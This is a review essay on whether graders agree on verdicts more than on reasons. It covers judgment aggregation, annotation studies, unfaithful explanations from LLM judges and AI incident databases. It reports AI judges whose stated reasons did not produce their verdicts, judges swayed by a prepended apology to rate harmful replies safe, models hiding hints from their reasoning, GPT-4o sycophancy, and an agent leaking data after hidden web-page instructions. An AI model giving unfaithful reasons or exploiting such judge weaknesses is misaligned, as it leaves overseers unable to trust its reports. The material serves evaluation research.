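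List also describes the opposite case, in which people can tell that something is wrong without knowing what. The board of a space agency must decide whether a shuttle is free of serious risk. If a component is faulty, each expert has a better than even chance of noticing a risk, but a less than even chance of identifying the faulty component. Suppose each expert notices the risk with probability 0.6, and blames one of three components with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A panel of 101 independent experts would detect the risk by majority vote about 98% of the time. But a majority would almost never blame the same component, so if the panel voted on each component separately, it would almost always declare the shuttle safe.

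The best theoretical case for trusting a verdict over its reasons is probably that the verdict is a broad claim that many kinds of evidence can support, while the reasons are narrow claims about mechanisms. When graders can check the criteria directly, such as whether a reply leaks a name, there is less basis for expecting their verdicts to be more reliable than their reasons.

Both methods also have a bias, which matters when one kind of error is worse than the other. Under an "any violation" rule, voting on the verdict flags everything that voting on each criterion would flag, and some other items too. It therefore misses fewer real problems but raises more false alarms.

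Voters can also manipulate a vote on reasons. In the table of three reviewers, Reviewer 1 thinks the reply is unsafe but knows that a vote on the premises will release it. Reviewer 1 can get it withheld by falsely claiming that it leaks private data. List points out that voters have no such incentive when they vote only on the verdict. If all the voters care only about the outcome and vote strategically, voting on the premises produces the same verdict as voting on the verdict directly, and the recorded reasons are then useless as evidence of what anyone believed.

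All these results depend on voters making their errors independently. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that the jury theorem still holds when shared opinion leaders have some influence on voters, but not when that influence is overwhelming. Ten LLM judges that miss the same problems may be little more reliable than one.

### Agreeing without a theory

People can sometimes agree on how to settle a case even if they will never agree on the theory behind it. The law professor Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement" in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), and argues that it is often a good thing. For example, people can support the same law to protect endangered species without agreeing on why. Some may believe we have duties to nature, others that species keep ecosystems stable, and others that an obscure plant might yield a medicine.

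Sunstein's best example is probably the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for criminal punishment. Some people wanted them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the commissioners disagreed about the ranking. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime efficiently, but no evidence linked small differences in sentences to crime rates. The commission therefore adopted neither theory and based its guidelines mainly on average past sentences.

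Some of Sunstein's arguments for this approach are about knowledge. People can know that snow melts or that slavery is wrong without being able to say exactly why. A general theory of something like free speech is likely to be too crude because several values are at stake, and judgements about particular cases may be more dependable than any theory that tries to explain them all. Judges also have many cases to decide and limited time.

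Other arguments are political. Shallow reasons let people show respect for each other's deepest commitments. They also make losing a decision less painful, because the losers' whole outlook has not been ruled out, and they leave room for views to change. The arguments about knowledge and time apply fairly well to safety grading, but the political ones apply less well, since a grader has little at stake in a vote on a chatbot's reply.

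Sunstein accepts the most obvious objection, that people can agree on something wrong. If past sentences reflected ignorance or prejudice, the commission wrote those faults into its guidelines. Theory is one of the main ways of finding such errors, because it requires people to explain why two cases that look alike should be treated alike.

Another objection, which List associates with the philosophers Philip Pettit and Ronald Dworkin, is that a group owes people reasons. Pettit holds that a group should be able to justify its decisions to the people it affects, and Dworkin holds that its decisions should fit together as a coherent whole. A bare majority might reflect only a passing mood. Bovens and Rabinowicz add that voting on premises makes a decision easier to contest, because people can see which premise to dispute. A developer would find it hard to appeal an "unsafe" verdict if the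 panel could agree on nothing else.

People who agree for different reasons may also disagree about the next case. Those who protect species because they might yield medicines and those who value species in themselves will disagree about protecting a species that has no conceivable use. Past agreement on verdicts is good evidence of future agreement only if the new cases resemble the old ones in the respects each person cares about.

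In Sunstein's main examples from law, judges agree on both the result and a modest, low-level explanation for it, and leave only the grand theory open. If one grader cites "privacy" and another cites "medical advice", they already differ on the low-level explanation. Sunstein's arguments support graders who share a privacy rule but disagree about why privacy matters, but they give much less support to graders who can't agree on which rule the reply broke.

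### People and models on moral questions

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) measured agreement on both verdicts and principles. They chose 500 short English items from ETHICS, a set of moral questions, taking 100 from each of five areas. Three people from a pool of five judged each item and gave a reason. Seven language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, did the same.

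Agreement on verdicts was fairly high. The human annotators had an agreement of 0.881 and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.755, and the three models named above matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of items.

Agreement on reasons was lower. For everyday wrongdoing and some questions about duties, annotators could choose several of ten moral principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises. For other questions, they had to choose one option. The first two rows below show Jaccard overlap, and the last two show the share of pairs that made the same choice. "Leading models" are the three named above.

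| Reason given | Among people | Between people and models | Among leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday wrongdoing | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Principles, duties and excuses | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Why an excuse succeeds or fails | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Why a claim of justice succeeds or fails | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

If each annotator had picked exactly one principle, an overlap of 0.420 would mean that two annotators picked the same one 42% of the time. The overlap scores can't be compared directly with the 0.881 for verdicts, because they penalize partial matches and annotators have many more ways to differ on principles. The two single-choice measures, which allow a fairer comparison, are higher than the overlap scores but still well below agreement on verdicts.

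The low overlap among people is more striking than the gap between people and models, which Machidon and colleagues emphasize. People's reasons overlapped with each other at 0.420 and with models' reasons at 0.350, so most of the shortfall from perfect overlap between people and models also exists among people alone. The leading models overlapped with each other much more than people did, so a panel of them could give very consistent reasons that many human graders would not have chosen.

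People and models also differed in a consistent way that random disagreement wouldn't produce. In one item, someone is told they are supposed to pay cash at a toll booth and replies that they don't have to because they stole the car. Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classified it as morally wrong. Across the questions about excuses, people chose "irrelevant" most often, in 38% of their answers, while the models chose "morally wrong" about 56% of the time.

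The study has some limits. All five annotators had broadly Central European backgrounds. The researchers deliberately picked items with moral substance, which probably increased the number of plausible reasons per item. The figures for reasons cover only three of the five areas included in the verdict figures. Machidon and colleagues also don't report the overlap in reasons separately for pairs who gave the same verdict, so disagreement about verdicts could account for part of the low scores. And the study compares only the stated principles of people and models, which may not be the ones that determined their verdicts.

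### One label, several readings

Research on language inference provides a cleaner test because it looks specifically at people who chose the same label. Annotators read two sentences and decide whether the first makes the second true, makes it false, or leaves it open. The questions are usually about ordinary facts, so moral disagreement can't explain much of the variation.

In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) had 48 English speakers label 122 items and explain their choices. The resulting dataset, LiveNLI, contains 1,415 explanations. For 16 of the items, about 13%, people chose the same label for very different reasons, which the researchers call within-label variation.

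In one item, a speaker complains of being sick of winter because everything looks dead, and annotators judged the sentence "I'm so sick of summer". One annotator called it false because the speaker was talking about winter, not summer. Another called it false because someone who hates dead plants probably loves summer. The first annotator took both sentences to be about the same season, while the second took them to be about different seasons and inferred how the speaker would feel about summer.

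A later study, *LITEX* (2025), found much more variation. It sorted explanations into eight kinds of reasoning, such as noticing that something isn't mentioned or using knowledge of social customs. Of 1,002 items with at least three explanations each, 613 (61%) had more than one kind of reasoning for the same label. The share was 78% when the second sentence followed from the first, and 48% when the first left open whether the second was true. Two annotators who sorted a separate sample agreed closely (kappa 0.862), so careless sorting is unlikely to explain the result.

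The 13% and 61% measure different things. Jiang and colleagues counted only explanations that focused on different parts of the sentences or made different assumptions, while *LITEX* counted any difference in category. The people who wrote the *LITEX* explanations were also given the label in advance, which may have led to more varied reasons than if they had chosen it themselves.

In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by applying the same categories to LiveNLI and another dataset, VariErr, in which people explained labels they had chosen themselves. They looked at items that the same four people had labelled. Even when all four chose the same label, two of them used different kinds of reasoning 38% of the time in LiveNLI and 24% of the time in VariErr.

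Hong and colleagues also found that people often chose the same label for different reasons, although those who reasoned in the same way usually chose the same label. This is partly expected, because some kinds of reasoning point strongly to one label. For instance, people who explain that something isn't mentioned usually leave the question open.

Annotators can also give the same reason and reach different verdicts. In one item, two annotators judged the statement that an author's hunches about managing agencies were unrealistic. Both pointed out that this wasn't stated in the text, but one left the question open and the other called the statement false. Two safety graders would split in the same way if one treated missing evidence as a failure and the other treated it as a reason to withhold judgement.

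Personal habits account for some of the variation. In LiveNLI, one annotator relied on background knowledge about the world in 54% of explanations, while another did so in 16%. If safety graders differ in the same way, differences in their reasons may come as much from the graders as from the replies.

### When different reasons are compatible

All of this evidence is open to the same objection, which is that several reasons can be true at once. The two graders of the clinic's reply, for example, didn't contradict each other. Machidon and colleagues raise this objection to their own low overlap scores, noting that a harmful act may also be disrespectful, dishonest or a breach of trust.

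The objection is right about a lot of the data. Suppose two perfect raters judge a reply that violates three criteria equally plainly, and each stops at the first violation they notice, which could be any of the three. They will always agree on the verdict but write down the same reason only a third of the time, even though they don't disagree about anything. Forms that allow only one reason create the same problem. In the toll booth item, the theft is both morally wrong and irrelevant to the duty to pay, so people and models may have differed only about which fact to put first.

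But some reasons do conflict. The two annotators who judged the sentence about summer can't both be right about whether the two sentences refer to the same season. In List's habitat example, the legislators vote against each other's reasons rather than just failing to mention them. An empty box could mean "no", "I didn't check" or "true, but less important", and an overlap score treats all three the same.

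The practical test is whether each grader would accept the other's reason if asked. Suppose the clinic's engineers stop the chatbot from leaking patient records but leave in the advice to double the dose. If the grader who cited privacy also thinks the advice is dangerous, both graders will still mark the new reply unsafe. If that grader thinks the advice is fine, the two will disagree, and no one could have predicted this from their earlier labels.

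## When the stated reason did not produce the verdict

Asking graders whether they accept each other's reasons only helps if they know what their own reasons were, and they may not. Explaining a judgement is a separate task from making it, so a grader can reach the same verdict every time and still give reasons that played no part in reaching it. There is evidence of this in both people and language models.

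### People explaining their own choices

In their classic paper *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. They reviewed experiments in which something influenced people without their knowing.

In the best-known experiment, researchers asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, then explain their choice. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

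In another experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a foreign accent. Some saw him behave warmly and others coldly. Students who saw the cold version disliked him, which made them more likely to find his accent irritating, but they thought the accent had caused their dislike.

People also report being influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson asked people how much electric shock they would accept in an experiment, and told some of them that the shocks would do no permanent damage. The reassurance made no difference to the answers, but most people thought it had.

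Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain themselves much as an outside observer would, by picking a plausible cause. But when the real cause is obvious and plausible, people will usually name it. A grader who flags a reply because it contains bomb instructions will probably say so.

Some critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report on. They also reanalysed one of the experiments and found clear evidence that people did have access to their reasons. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls the review selective and argues that an analysis of demand characteristics, the hints that tell participants what an experimenter expects, undermines the results. It also disputes the inference that participants must be guessing if observers give the same explanations, because someone who knows why they acted can still agree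 with an observer who guesses well.

One critic, White, argued that people report more accurately when they remember the relevant events, but *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) found no evidence for this in White's own data. The debate continues, and *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) contends that sceptical readings of the stocking experiment misidentify what introspection is about.

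If position had no effect, about 25% of shoppers in the stocking study would have chosen the right-hand pair. In fact 40% did, so position has to account for only 15 percentage points, and many of the shoppers who denied its influence could have been right about themselves. But any shopper who cited better quality gave a false reason, because the pairs didn't differ.

*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) tested explanations of individual choices. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had picked it. Many didn't notice the swap and explained a choice they had never made. The reasons they gave differed very little from the reasons other people gave for real choices.

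The detail and confidence of an explanation are therefore weak evidence that it is true. The experiment doesn't show that people also invent reasons for choices they actually made, and a grader with a written policy has more guidance than someone comparing faces. But a reviewer who reads only the explanations would have trouble telling which ones were invented.

### Changing a cue that should not matter

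Language models are easier to test than people, because researchers can give a model the same item twice with one detail changed. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple did this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), using five small open models as judges. Each judge read a document and two summaries, chose the better summary or declared a tie, and explained its decision. In most of the tests, the summaries were paraphrases written by the same model, so they differed little in substance.

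The researchers then varied the labels attributing one summary to an LLM and the other to older summarizing software. The judge saw no labels, true labels, swapped labels, or a credible but uninformative badge. In a fifth condition, it gave a verdict after seeing swapped labels and then saw the true ones.

A judge is "cue-invariant" if the labels affect neither its verdicts nor its explanations. Write $X$ for the texts, $C$ for the labels, $r$ for the ranking, $e$ for the explanation and $\phi(e)$ for some measurable property of the explanation. The two conditions are

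$$\Pr(r \mid X, C) = \Pr(r \mid X), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X, C] = \mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X]$$

The test has four possible results:

| | Explanation stays the same | Explanation changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict stays the same** | The label had no visible effect | The label affected the explanation alone |
| **Verdict changes** | The label moved the verdict, and the explanation gives no sign of it | The label moved both |

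Tapwal and colleagues often got the result in the top right. They measured how far an explanation moved by converting both versions into numerical vectors and calculating

$$\delta = \frac{1 - \cos(e_{\text{label}}, e_{\text{blind}})}{2}$$

which is 0 for identical explanations and 1 for opposite ones. Among items where the verdict stayed the same, the average distance was between 0.75 and 0.81 for every judge.

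These distances are suspiciously large. Two unrelated texts would score about 0.5 on this formula, so two comments on the same pair of summaries should score well below that. When the researchers changed the style of a summary instead of its label, the ordinary judges' explanations changed by only 0.13 to 0.18. It is safer to conclude only that the explanations changed, not by how much.

Most of the changes also didn't shift the explanation toward the side that the label favoured. Even for Mistral-7B, the most susceptible judge, only about 43% of explanations were closer in meaning to that side. For three of the five judges, the share was 10% or less. Some of the changes could be harmless rewording, or a switch between reasons that were both true.

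The results for verdicts are harder to interpret. The main measure is the share of all movement in verdicts that goes towards the summary favoured by the label. Ordinary judges scored 1.00 with true labels and about 0 with swapped ones. But the measure ignores the size of the movement, so a judge that went from choosing a summary 50% of the time to 51% could score 1.00. Judges that trusted labels should also have followed the swapped ones, so perhaps the presence of labels pushed the judges towards one summary regardless of the labels' content.

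Revealing the true labels after a verdict had the clearest effect, with ordinary judges changing their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time. This may be partly because a correction prompts a judge to reconsider, and the summaries were too similar to give it much reason to keep its original verdict.

The study covers only summaries and reports no confidence intervals. Passing its test wouldn't prove that an explanation is true. A judge that always writes "clearer and more complete" would have perfectly stable but uninformative explanations. Tapwal and colleagues therefore treat cue invariance as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation.

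Tapwal and colleagues cite two studies that found similar problems in larger models. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that models used hidden cues to answer questions and left those cues out of their written reasoning. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, found that newer models seldom mentioned hints that had clearly influenced their answers.

### When an apology looks like safety

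In safety grading, one such cue is an apology. Models often apologize when they refuse a dangerous request, so a judge could learn to rate replies as safe because they contain an apology, without ever assessing the danger.

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested this with 11 judges and replies to 576 safety-related prompts. They compared each reply with a copy that had an irrelevant addition. In one example, a user asks for tweets claiming that chemtrails are real, and the reply provides them. The altered copy begins "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" and then provides the same tweets. A judge should rate the two as equally safe.

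Most judges preferred the version with the apology, by a net margin of up to 98%. The margin was 83% for GPT-4o and 66% for the larger Llama 3 model. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, and the smaller Command R preferred the version without the apology by 49%.

The effect was smaller in a more realistic test, where judges compared replies from two models. Adding apologies to one model's replies changed its win rate by up to 15 percentage points. Swapping the order of the replies could change it by nearly 30 points. Fake citations tended to make replies look less safe, and longer wording had almost no effect. All the judges date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

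High agreement with human graders doesn't show that a judge's stated reason produced its verdict. Suppose human graders mark 50 of 100 replies safe. Of those 50, 40 begin with an apology, as do 5 of the unsafe ones. A judge that checks only for an apology will match the humans on 85 replies, for a kappa of 0.70. That is enough for tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's thresholds, even though the judge never checks whether the rest of the reply is safe. It will fail badly on a model that apologizes before complying with harmful requests.

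Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges that agreed more with humans were not necessarily more robust to irrelevant features. Larger models generally agreed with humans more often than smaller ones, but they were not consistently more robust. A panel of three judges with partly offsetting biases did better than most individual judges, though apologies and order still affected its verdicts.

This study measured choices and didn't examine the judges' explanations. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) looks for the causes of a model's verdicts without asking the model. It uses two techniques to extract the passages on which a classifier depended when predicting whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. One of them, MaRC, did well on a standard test of whether removing the passages reduces the classifier's confidence,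 scoring 0.78 compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen passages.

A legal expert then read the extracted passages for ten cases. In seven cases with MaRC and nine with the other technique, the passages neither supported a violation nor were sufficient to establish one. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based". The fragments may describe fairly well what influenced the classifier and still be terrible grounds for its verdict, which is the opposite of a plausible story made up afterwards. However, the sample is small, and the techniques may be partly at fault because they cut sentences in half.

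### Explanations that don't fit their verdicts

An explanation can sometimes be checked against the verdict. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether pieces of code met their written requirements. They used more than 700 tasks, each with a correct and a faulty version of the code, so they knew the right verdict and, for the faulty code, the right reason.

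GPT-4o first checked whether each explanation supported its verdict, regardless of whether the verdict was right. Outright contradictions were uncommon. As reviewers, GPT-4o produced 61 and Mistral Small produced 158, each in more than 2,800 explained reviews, or about 2% and 6%. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o was checking its own explanations as well as the other models'.

When GPT-4o's verdict contradicted its explanation, 93% of the time it had rejected code that the explanation described as fine. When Gemini 2.0 Flash's verdict contradicted its explanation, 88% of the time it had accepted code despite describing a defect. Engineers who see only Gemini's verdict will miss the defect it described, and if they also read the explanation, they won't know which to believe.

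Jin and Chen also checked whether reviewers that correctly rejected faulty code had correctly identified what was wrong with it. Their explanations matched the symptom, such as incorrect output, in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. They matched the type of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases.

Some of the gap comes from the categories, so it is weaker evidence of being right for the wrong reason than it looks. There were only a few symptoms to choose from, and "incorrect output" fits many bugs. The bug types are also easy to confuse. In Jin and Chen's example, a function that counts digits stops when a number reaches 12 instead of 0. The model's explanation identified the faulty condition and gave the correct one, which was enough for an engineer to fix the code. It still counted as a mismatch because it described the problem as missing logic, while the official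 label was "value misuse".

Explanations for rejecting correct code are more clearly invented, since the code has no fault to find. Of 4,190 such explanations, 48% claimed an error in the program's logic and 14% cited a requirement that wasn't in the task.

### What happens when judges have to explain

In Jin and Chen's study, requiring a judge to explain its verdicts often made them worse, though one might expect it to make the judge more careful. The table shows how often each model rejected correct code on HumanEval, one of the three benchmarks.

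| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

Across five models and three benchmarks, compared with asking for a verdict alone, asking for an explanation as well raised false rejections in 8 of 15 comparisons and lowered them in 6, while asking for both an explanation and a fix raised them in all 15. Asking for more than a verdict sometimes reduced false acceptances. GPT-4o, for example, accepted 2.4% of the faulty HumanEval code when it gave only a verdict, and none when it also had to explain.

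The model was prompted to give its verdict before its explanation, so the explanation can't have produced the verdict. But requesting an explanation still changed the verdict. Perhaps instructions to justify a rejection and repair the code bias a model toward finding faults.

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*. They had 13 judges compare six answers to each of 650 questions in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. Their main measure was the share of pairs for which a judge's preference changed when the order was reversed. They also counted how many verdicts would have to change for a judge's preferences to form a consistent ranking.

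The judges normally explained their reasoning before giving a verdict. When asked for the verdict alone, 10 of the 13 judges became less consistent on easy pairs, where the answers came from models of very different ability. On hard pairs, where one model had written all the answers, 7 became less consistent and 6 became more consistent. The table shows the share of pairs with inconsistent verdicts for five of the judges.

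| Judge | Easy, with explanation | Easy, without | Hard, with explanation | Hard, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 15.2% | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |

Explanations greatly helped some weaker judges, made little difference to GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and made DeepSeek V3 less consistent. The comparison is imperfect for models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason before they answer even when prompted for only a verdict.

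Feng and colleagues think judges are inconsistent partly because they apply different standards to different pairs of answers. To test this, they had a judge write down its criteria once for each question and use them for every pair. This reduced order-related inconsistency by 16.1%, and the number of verdicts that would have to change to give a consistent ranking fell by 11.0%.

These results are compatible with Jin and Chen's. Feng and colleagues' judges explained first, so the explanation could guide the verdict, while Jin and Chen's reviewers explained afterwards. The two studies also measured different things. On one benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B rejected 92% of correct code and more than 99% of faulty code when it had to explain its verdicts, which made them extremely consistent but almost useless for telling correct code from faulty code.

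Having a judge explain before it gives a verdict isn't always enough either. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one of two summaries with redundant text, ordinary judges shifted towards the padded summary by 4 to 11 percentage points. Judges told to reason through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency shifted by 9 to 14 points. Judges that had to write down their evidence, with quotations, before scoring shifted by at most 2 points.

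An explanation can therefore make a verdict more consistent, and even help produce it, without revealing what triggered it. Suppose a reply opens with an apology and then gives instructions for making a weapon. The apology leads a judge to write that the reply declines the request, and that sentence leads it to answer "safe". The judge may do this every time. Anyone reading the explanation will see a sensible rule about refusals, and would have to delete the apology and run the judge again to learn that it mattered.

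## Incident databases: what happened and why it happened

Researchers can delete an apology and run an LLM judge again to see whether its verdict changes, but they can't rerun an accident to test what caused it. People who label AI incidents have to infer causes from public reports, which usually describe the harm much better than the fault behind it. Labelers sometimes agree more on harms than on causes, as this would suggest, but the gap can be small, and a few results show the opposite.

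### From news story to cause label

Editors of the AI Incident Database decide whether a public report describes "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, and group reports of the same event under one entry. Other researchers can then label the harm and its cause.

Deciding that an event belongs in the database already involves a judgement about causes. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that linking an AI system to a harm means claiming that the harm would not have happened without the system's behaviour. No report can show directly what would have happened otherwise. A legal duty to report incidents would fill only some of the other gaps, because it could reveal facts unavailable to outsiders, such as how a company configured its system, but could not recover facts lost to everyone, such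 as the contents of destroyed logs.

Outsiders know less about an incident as the questions become more technical. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) introduced the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy for labelling entries in the database. They say a system's goal is nearly always known and its method can often be worked out, but experts usually have to infer the technical fault.

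Suppose a news story reports that a social network mistranslated a post. An annotator can identify the system's goal, translation, from the story. To label the method, the annotator looks up earlier translation incidents and sees what kinds of model those systems used. To label the cause, the annotator checks which faults those models have had before and asks experts which of them could explain this mistake. The cause label therefore rests partly on analogies with other incidents, whose own labels may be inferences. Two annotators could agree only because they consulted the same earlier entries.

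In the first 41 incidents labelled this way, annotators recorded an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 technical causes per incident. They marked 51% of all labels "potential" rather than "known". A system can have several real faults, so a longer list of causes doesn't necessarily mean more uncertainty. If a scheme allows only one cause, people who accept the same list can choose different causes from it and appear to disagree.

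More evidence would settle some of these questions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) considers an agent that sends a user's private data to a stranger after reading hidden instructions on a web page. An investigator would want the agent's activity logs, its prompts, system documentation and details of the tools it used. Public databases rarely include these, partly because disclosure is voluntary and the material can be sensitive.

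Even full access to a system may not be enough to explain why an incident happened. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company had the model, the training data and the records of every change, but it could say only that several changes, which each looked beneficial on their own, may have caused the problem in combination.

### What each scheme calls a cause

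Researchers also mean different things by "cause". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) separates taxonomies that classify why an incident happened from those that classify the harm it did.

The harm taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, mainly classifies harms and covers only a few broad causes, such as a robustness failure. It separates tangible harm, such as an observable injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, which often depends on social norms. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced disagreement between annotators but did not eliminate it. Intangible harm is especially difficult to classify because annotators may be unable to tell whether it happened or only could have happened.

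GMF describes failures as technical faults, such as training data that misrepresent the cases a system will encounter. MIT's causal taxonomy instead records whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether the cause arose before or after deployment. Jiao and colleagues define failure more broadly to include bad product design, weak governance and misuse.

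The table applies these definitions to the school weapons detector that mistook a bag of chips for a gun and to a deepfake video meant to sway an election. Only "reliability failure" is a published label for the incident. The other labels are inferences from the definitions.

| Scheme | What counts as the cause | Weapons detector | Election deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMF | A technical fault | Perhaps unrepresentative training data | None, because the software worked |
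| MIT causal taxonomy | Who or what acted, with what intent, and when | AI, unintentional, after deployment | Person, intentional, after deployment |
| Jiao and colleagues | The mechanism closest to the harm | Reliability failure | Malicious use |

The three labels for the detector have nothing in common but are compatible. GMF has no cause to record for the deepfake, even though the ordinary explanation, that someone wanted to deceive voters, is obvious.

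MIT's questions are probably the easiest to answer from a news story, since reporters often mention whether someone meant to do harm. But the answers are the least useful to an engineer, because "AI, unintentional, after deployment" applies equally to a translation error and to the weapons detector incident.

The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies because its founders assumed that reasonable people could classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues think this variety can be useful, since each taxonomy helps answer different questions, but no one has applied any of them to the whole database.

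### Harm and cause in 1,331 incidents

In their study of incidents involving children, Jiao and colleagues measured agreement between two coders on both harms and causes. The coders independently labelled a random sample of 150 incidents. They also flagged incidents with a plausible worst case when it was unclear from the reports whether the harm had fully happened.

| What the coders labelled | Measure | Agreement |
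|---|---|---|
| Harm category | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.73 |
| Failure mode | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.67 |
| Worst-case flag, yes or no | Cohen's kappa | 0.58 |

The coders agreed more on harm than on failure mode, but by Krippendorff's thresholds both levels of agreement support only tentative conclusions. If the coders used each category about as often as it appears in the final dataset, they chose the same harm about 81% of the time and the same failure mode about 73% of the time.

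Chance could also account for the whole difference of 0.06, since with 150 incidents each alpha has a margin of error of very roughly 0.09.

Category design could also explain the difference. The harm figure covers broad categories such as "psychological" and "physical and health", not the narrower harm types within them, while the failure modes are the narrower labels within four families. Jiao and colleagues say that agreement was lowest where category boundaries are contested, such as between violations of contextual norms and noncompliance with governance rules, or between improper use and malicious use.

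Each of these pairs falls within a single family. Merging the failure modes into the four families would therefore remove those disagreements, and would probably raise alpha as well as raw agreement. The families would still provide some useful information because they help show who can act. For example, developers can fix a technical failure, and platforms can restrict misuse. But a regulator deciding whether a company broke a rule needs the narrower label.

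The worst-case flag is the most surprising result, because it had only two possible answers and still produced the lowest kappa. Kappa tends to be low when one answer is rare, which could explain some of this, but the study doesn't report how often the coders used the flag. The question is also difficult, because even a yes-or-no answer requires the coder to imagine what could have happened when the report doesn't establish what did.

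These figures affect how far the study's main conclusion can be trusted. Jiao and colleagues attribute 779 incidents to failures in deployment and its context and only 196 to the model's behaviour, and they argue that testing models can't prevent most of the reported harms. They may well be right, and disagreements over which deployment failure to record wouldn't change the total of 779. But that total could depend on their rule of recording only the failure closest to the harm, because many incidents involved several failures. They call all findings that depend on failure modes provisional, and they treat a link between a harm and a failure as an association, not proof of cause.

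Knowing the harm also doesn't help much in identifying the failure. Sexualization and sexual exploitation together account for 447 incidents. The most common failure modes among these were violations of contextual norms (138), malicious use (100) and noncompliance with governance rules (78). Coders could agree on the harm in all 447 incidents and still disagree about the failure mode in many of them.

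### One death and several candidate causes

Jiao and colleagues illustrate their method with the case of a fourteen-year-old boy who died by suicide in 2024. He had spent several months talking to a persona on Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with the personalities of fictional characters. The researchers label the harm "loss of life" and the primary failure "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design", which covers designs that encourage people to relate to a chatbot as if it were human.

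They also list two contributing failures. The service did not direct the boy to crisis support when he showed signs of self-harm, and it let a minor have emotionally intimate conversations with a chatbot. Each of the three failures suggests a different remedy: making the chatbot less humanlike, requiring it to escalate crises, or switching off intimate role-play for minors.

Coders could choose different primary failures here even if they all pick the mechanism closest to the harm. The humanlike design shaped the whole relationship, but the lack of a crisis response was arguably closer to the death.

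Even complete conversation logs could show only what the boy wrote and how the chatbot replied, not whether he would have lived if it had given him a crisis line or if he had never been able to use the chatbot. A search for a technical fault might find nothing, since the model may have behaved as its designers intended. Jiao and colleagues point out that a long series of conversations can end in harm even if no single reply crosses a safety threshold.

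The harm label also needed a rule. The researchers classified the case under "physical and health" because it ended in the boy's death, and used the failure mode to record the psychological process that came before. A coder who chose "psychological" would lower the measured agreement on harm, even though both coders knew that the boy had died and that the harm had developed over months.

### When harm is harder to judge

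Identifying what harm occurred is often easier than judging how bad it was. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents using only the incident reports.

The pilot measured agreement on ordered ratings with quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so ratings two levels apart count four times as much as ratings one level apart. Agreement between reviewers was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the EU AI Act's risk levels, which range from minimal to unacceptable.

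The agreement score for severity is low for a judgment so close to a headline verdict, but it comes from only two reviewers and ten incidents. The reviewers rated each incident for ten types of harm, which gives 100 severity ratings. There were only ten ratings for the EU AI Act, so changing one label moves raw agreement by ten percentage points, and MIT warns that weighted kappa is even more sensitive.

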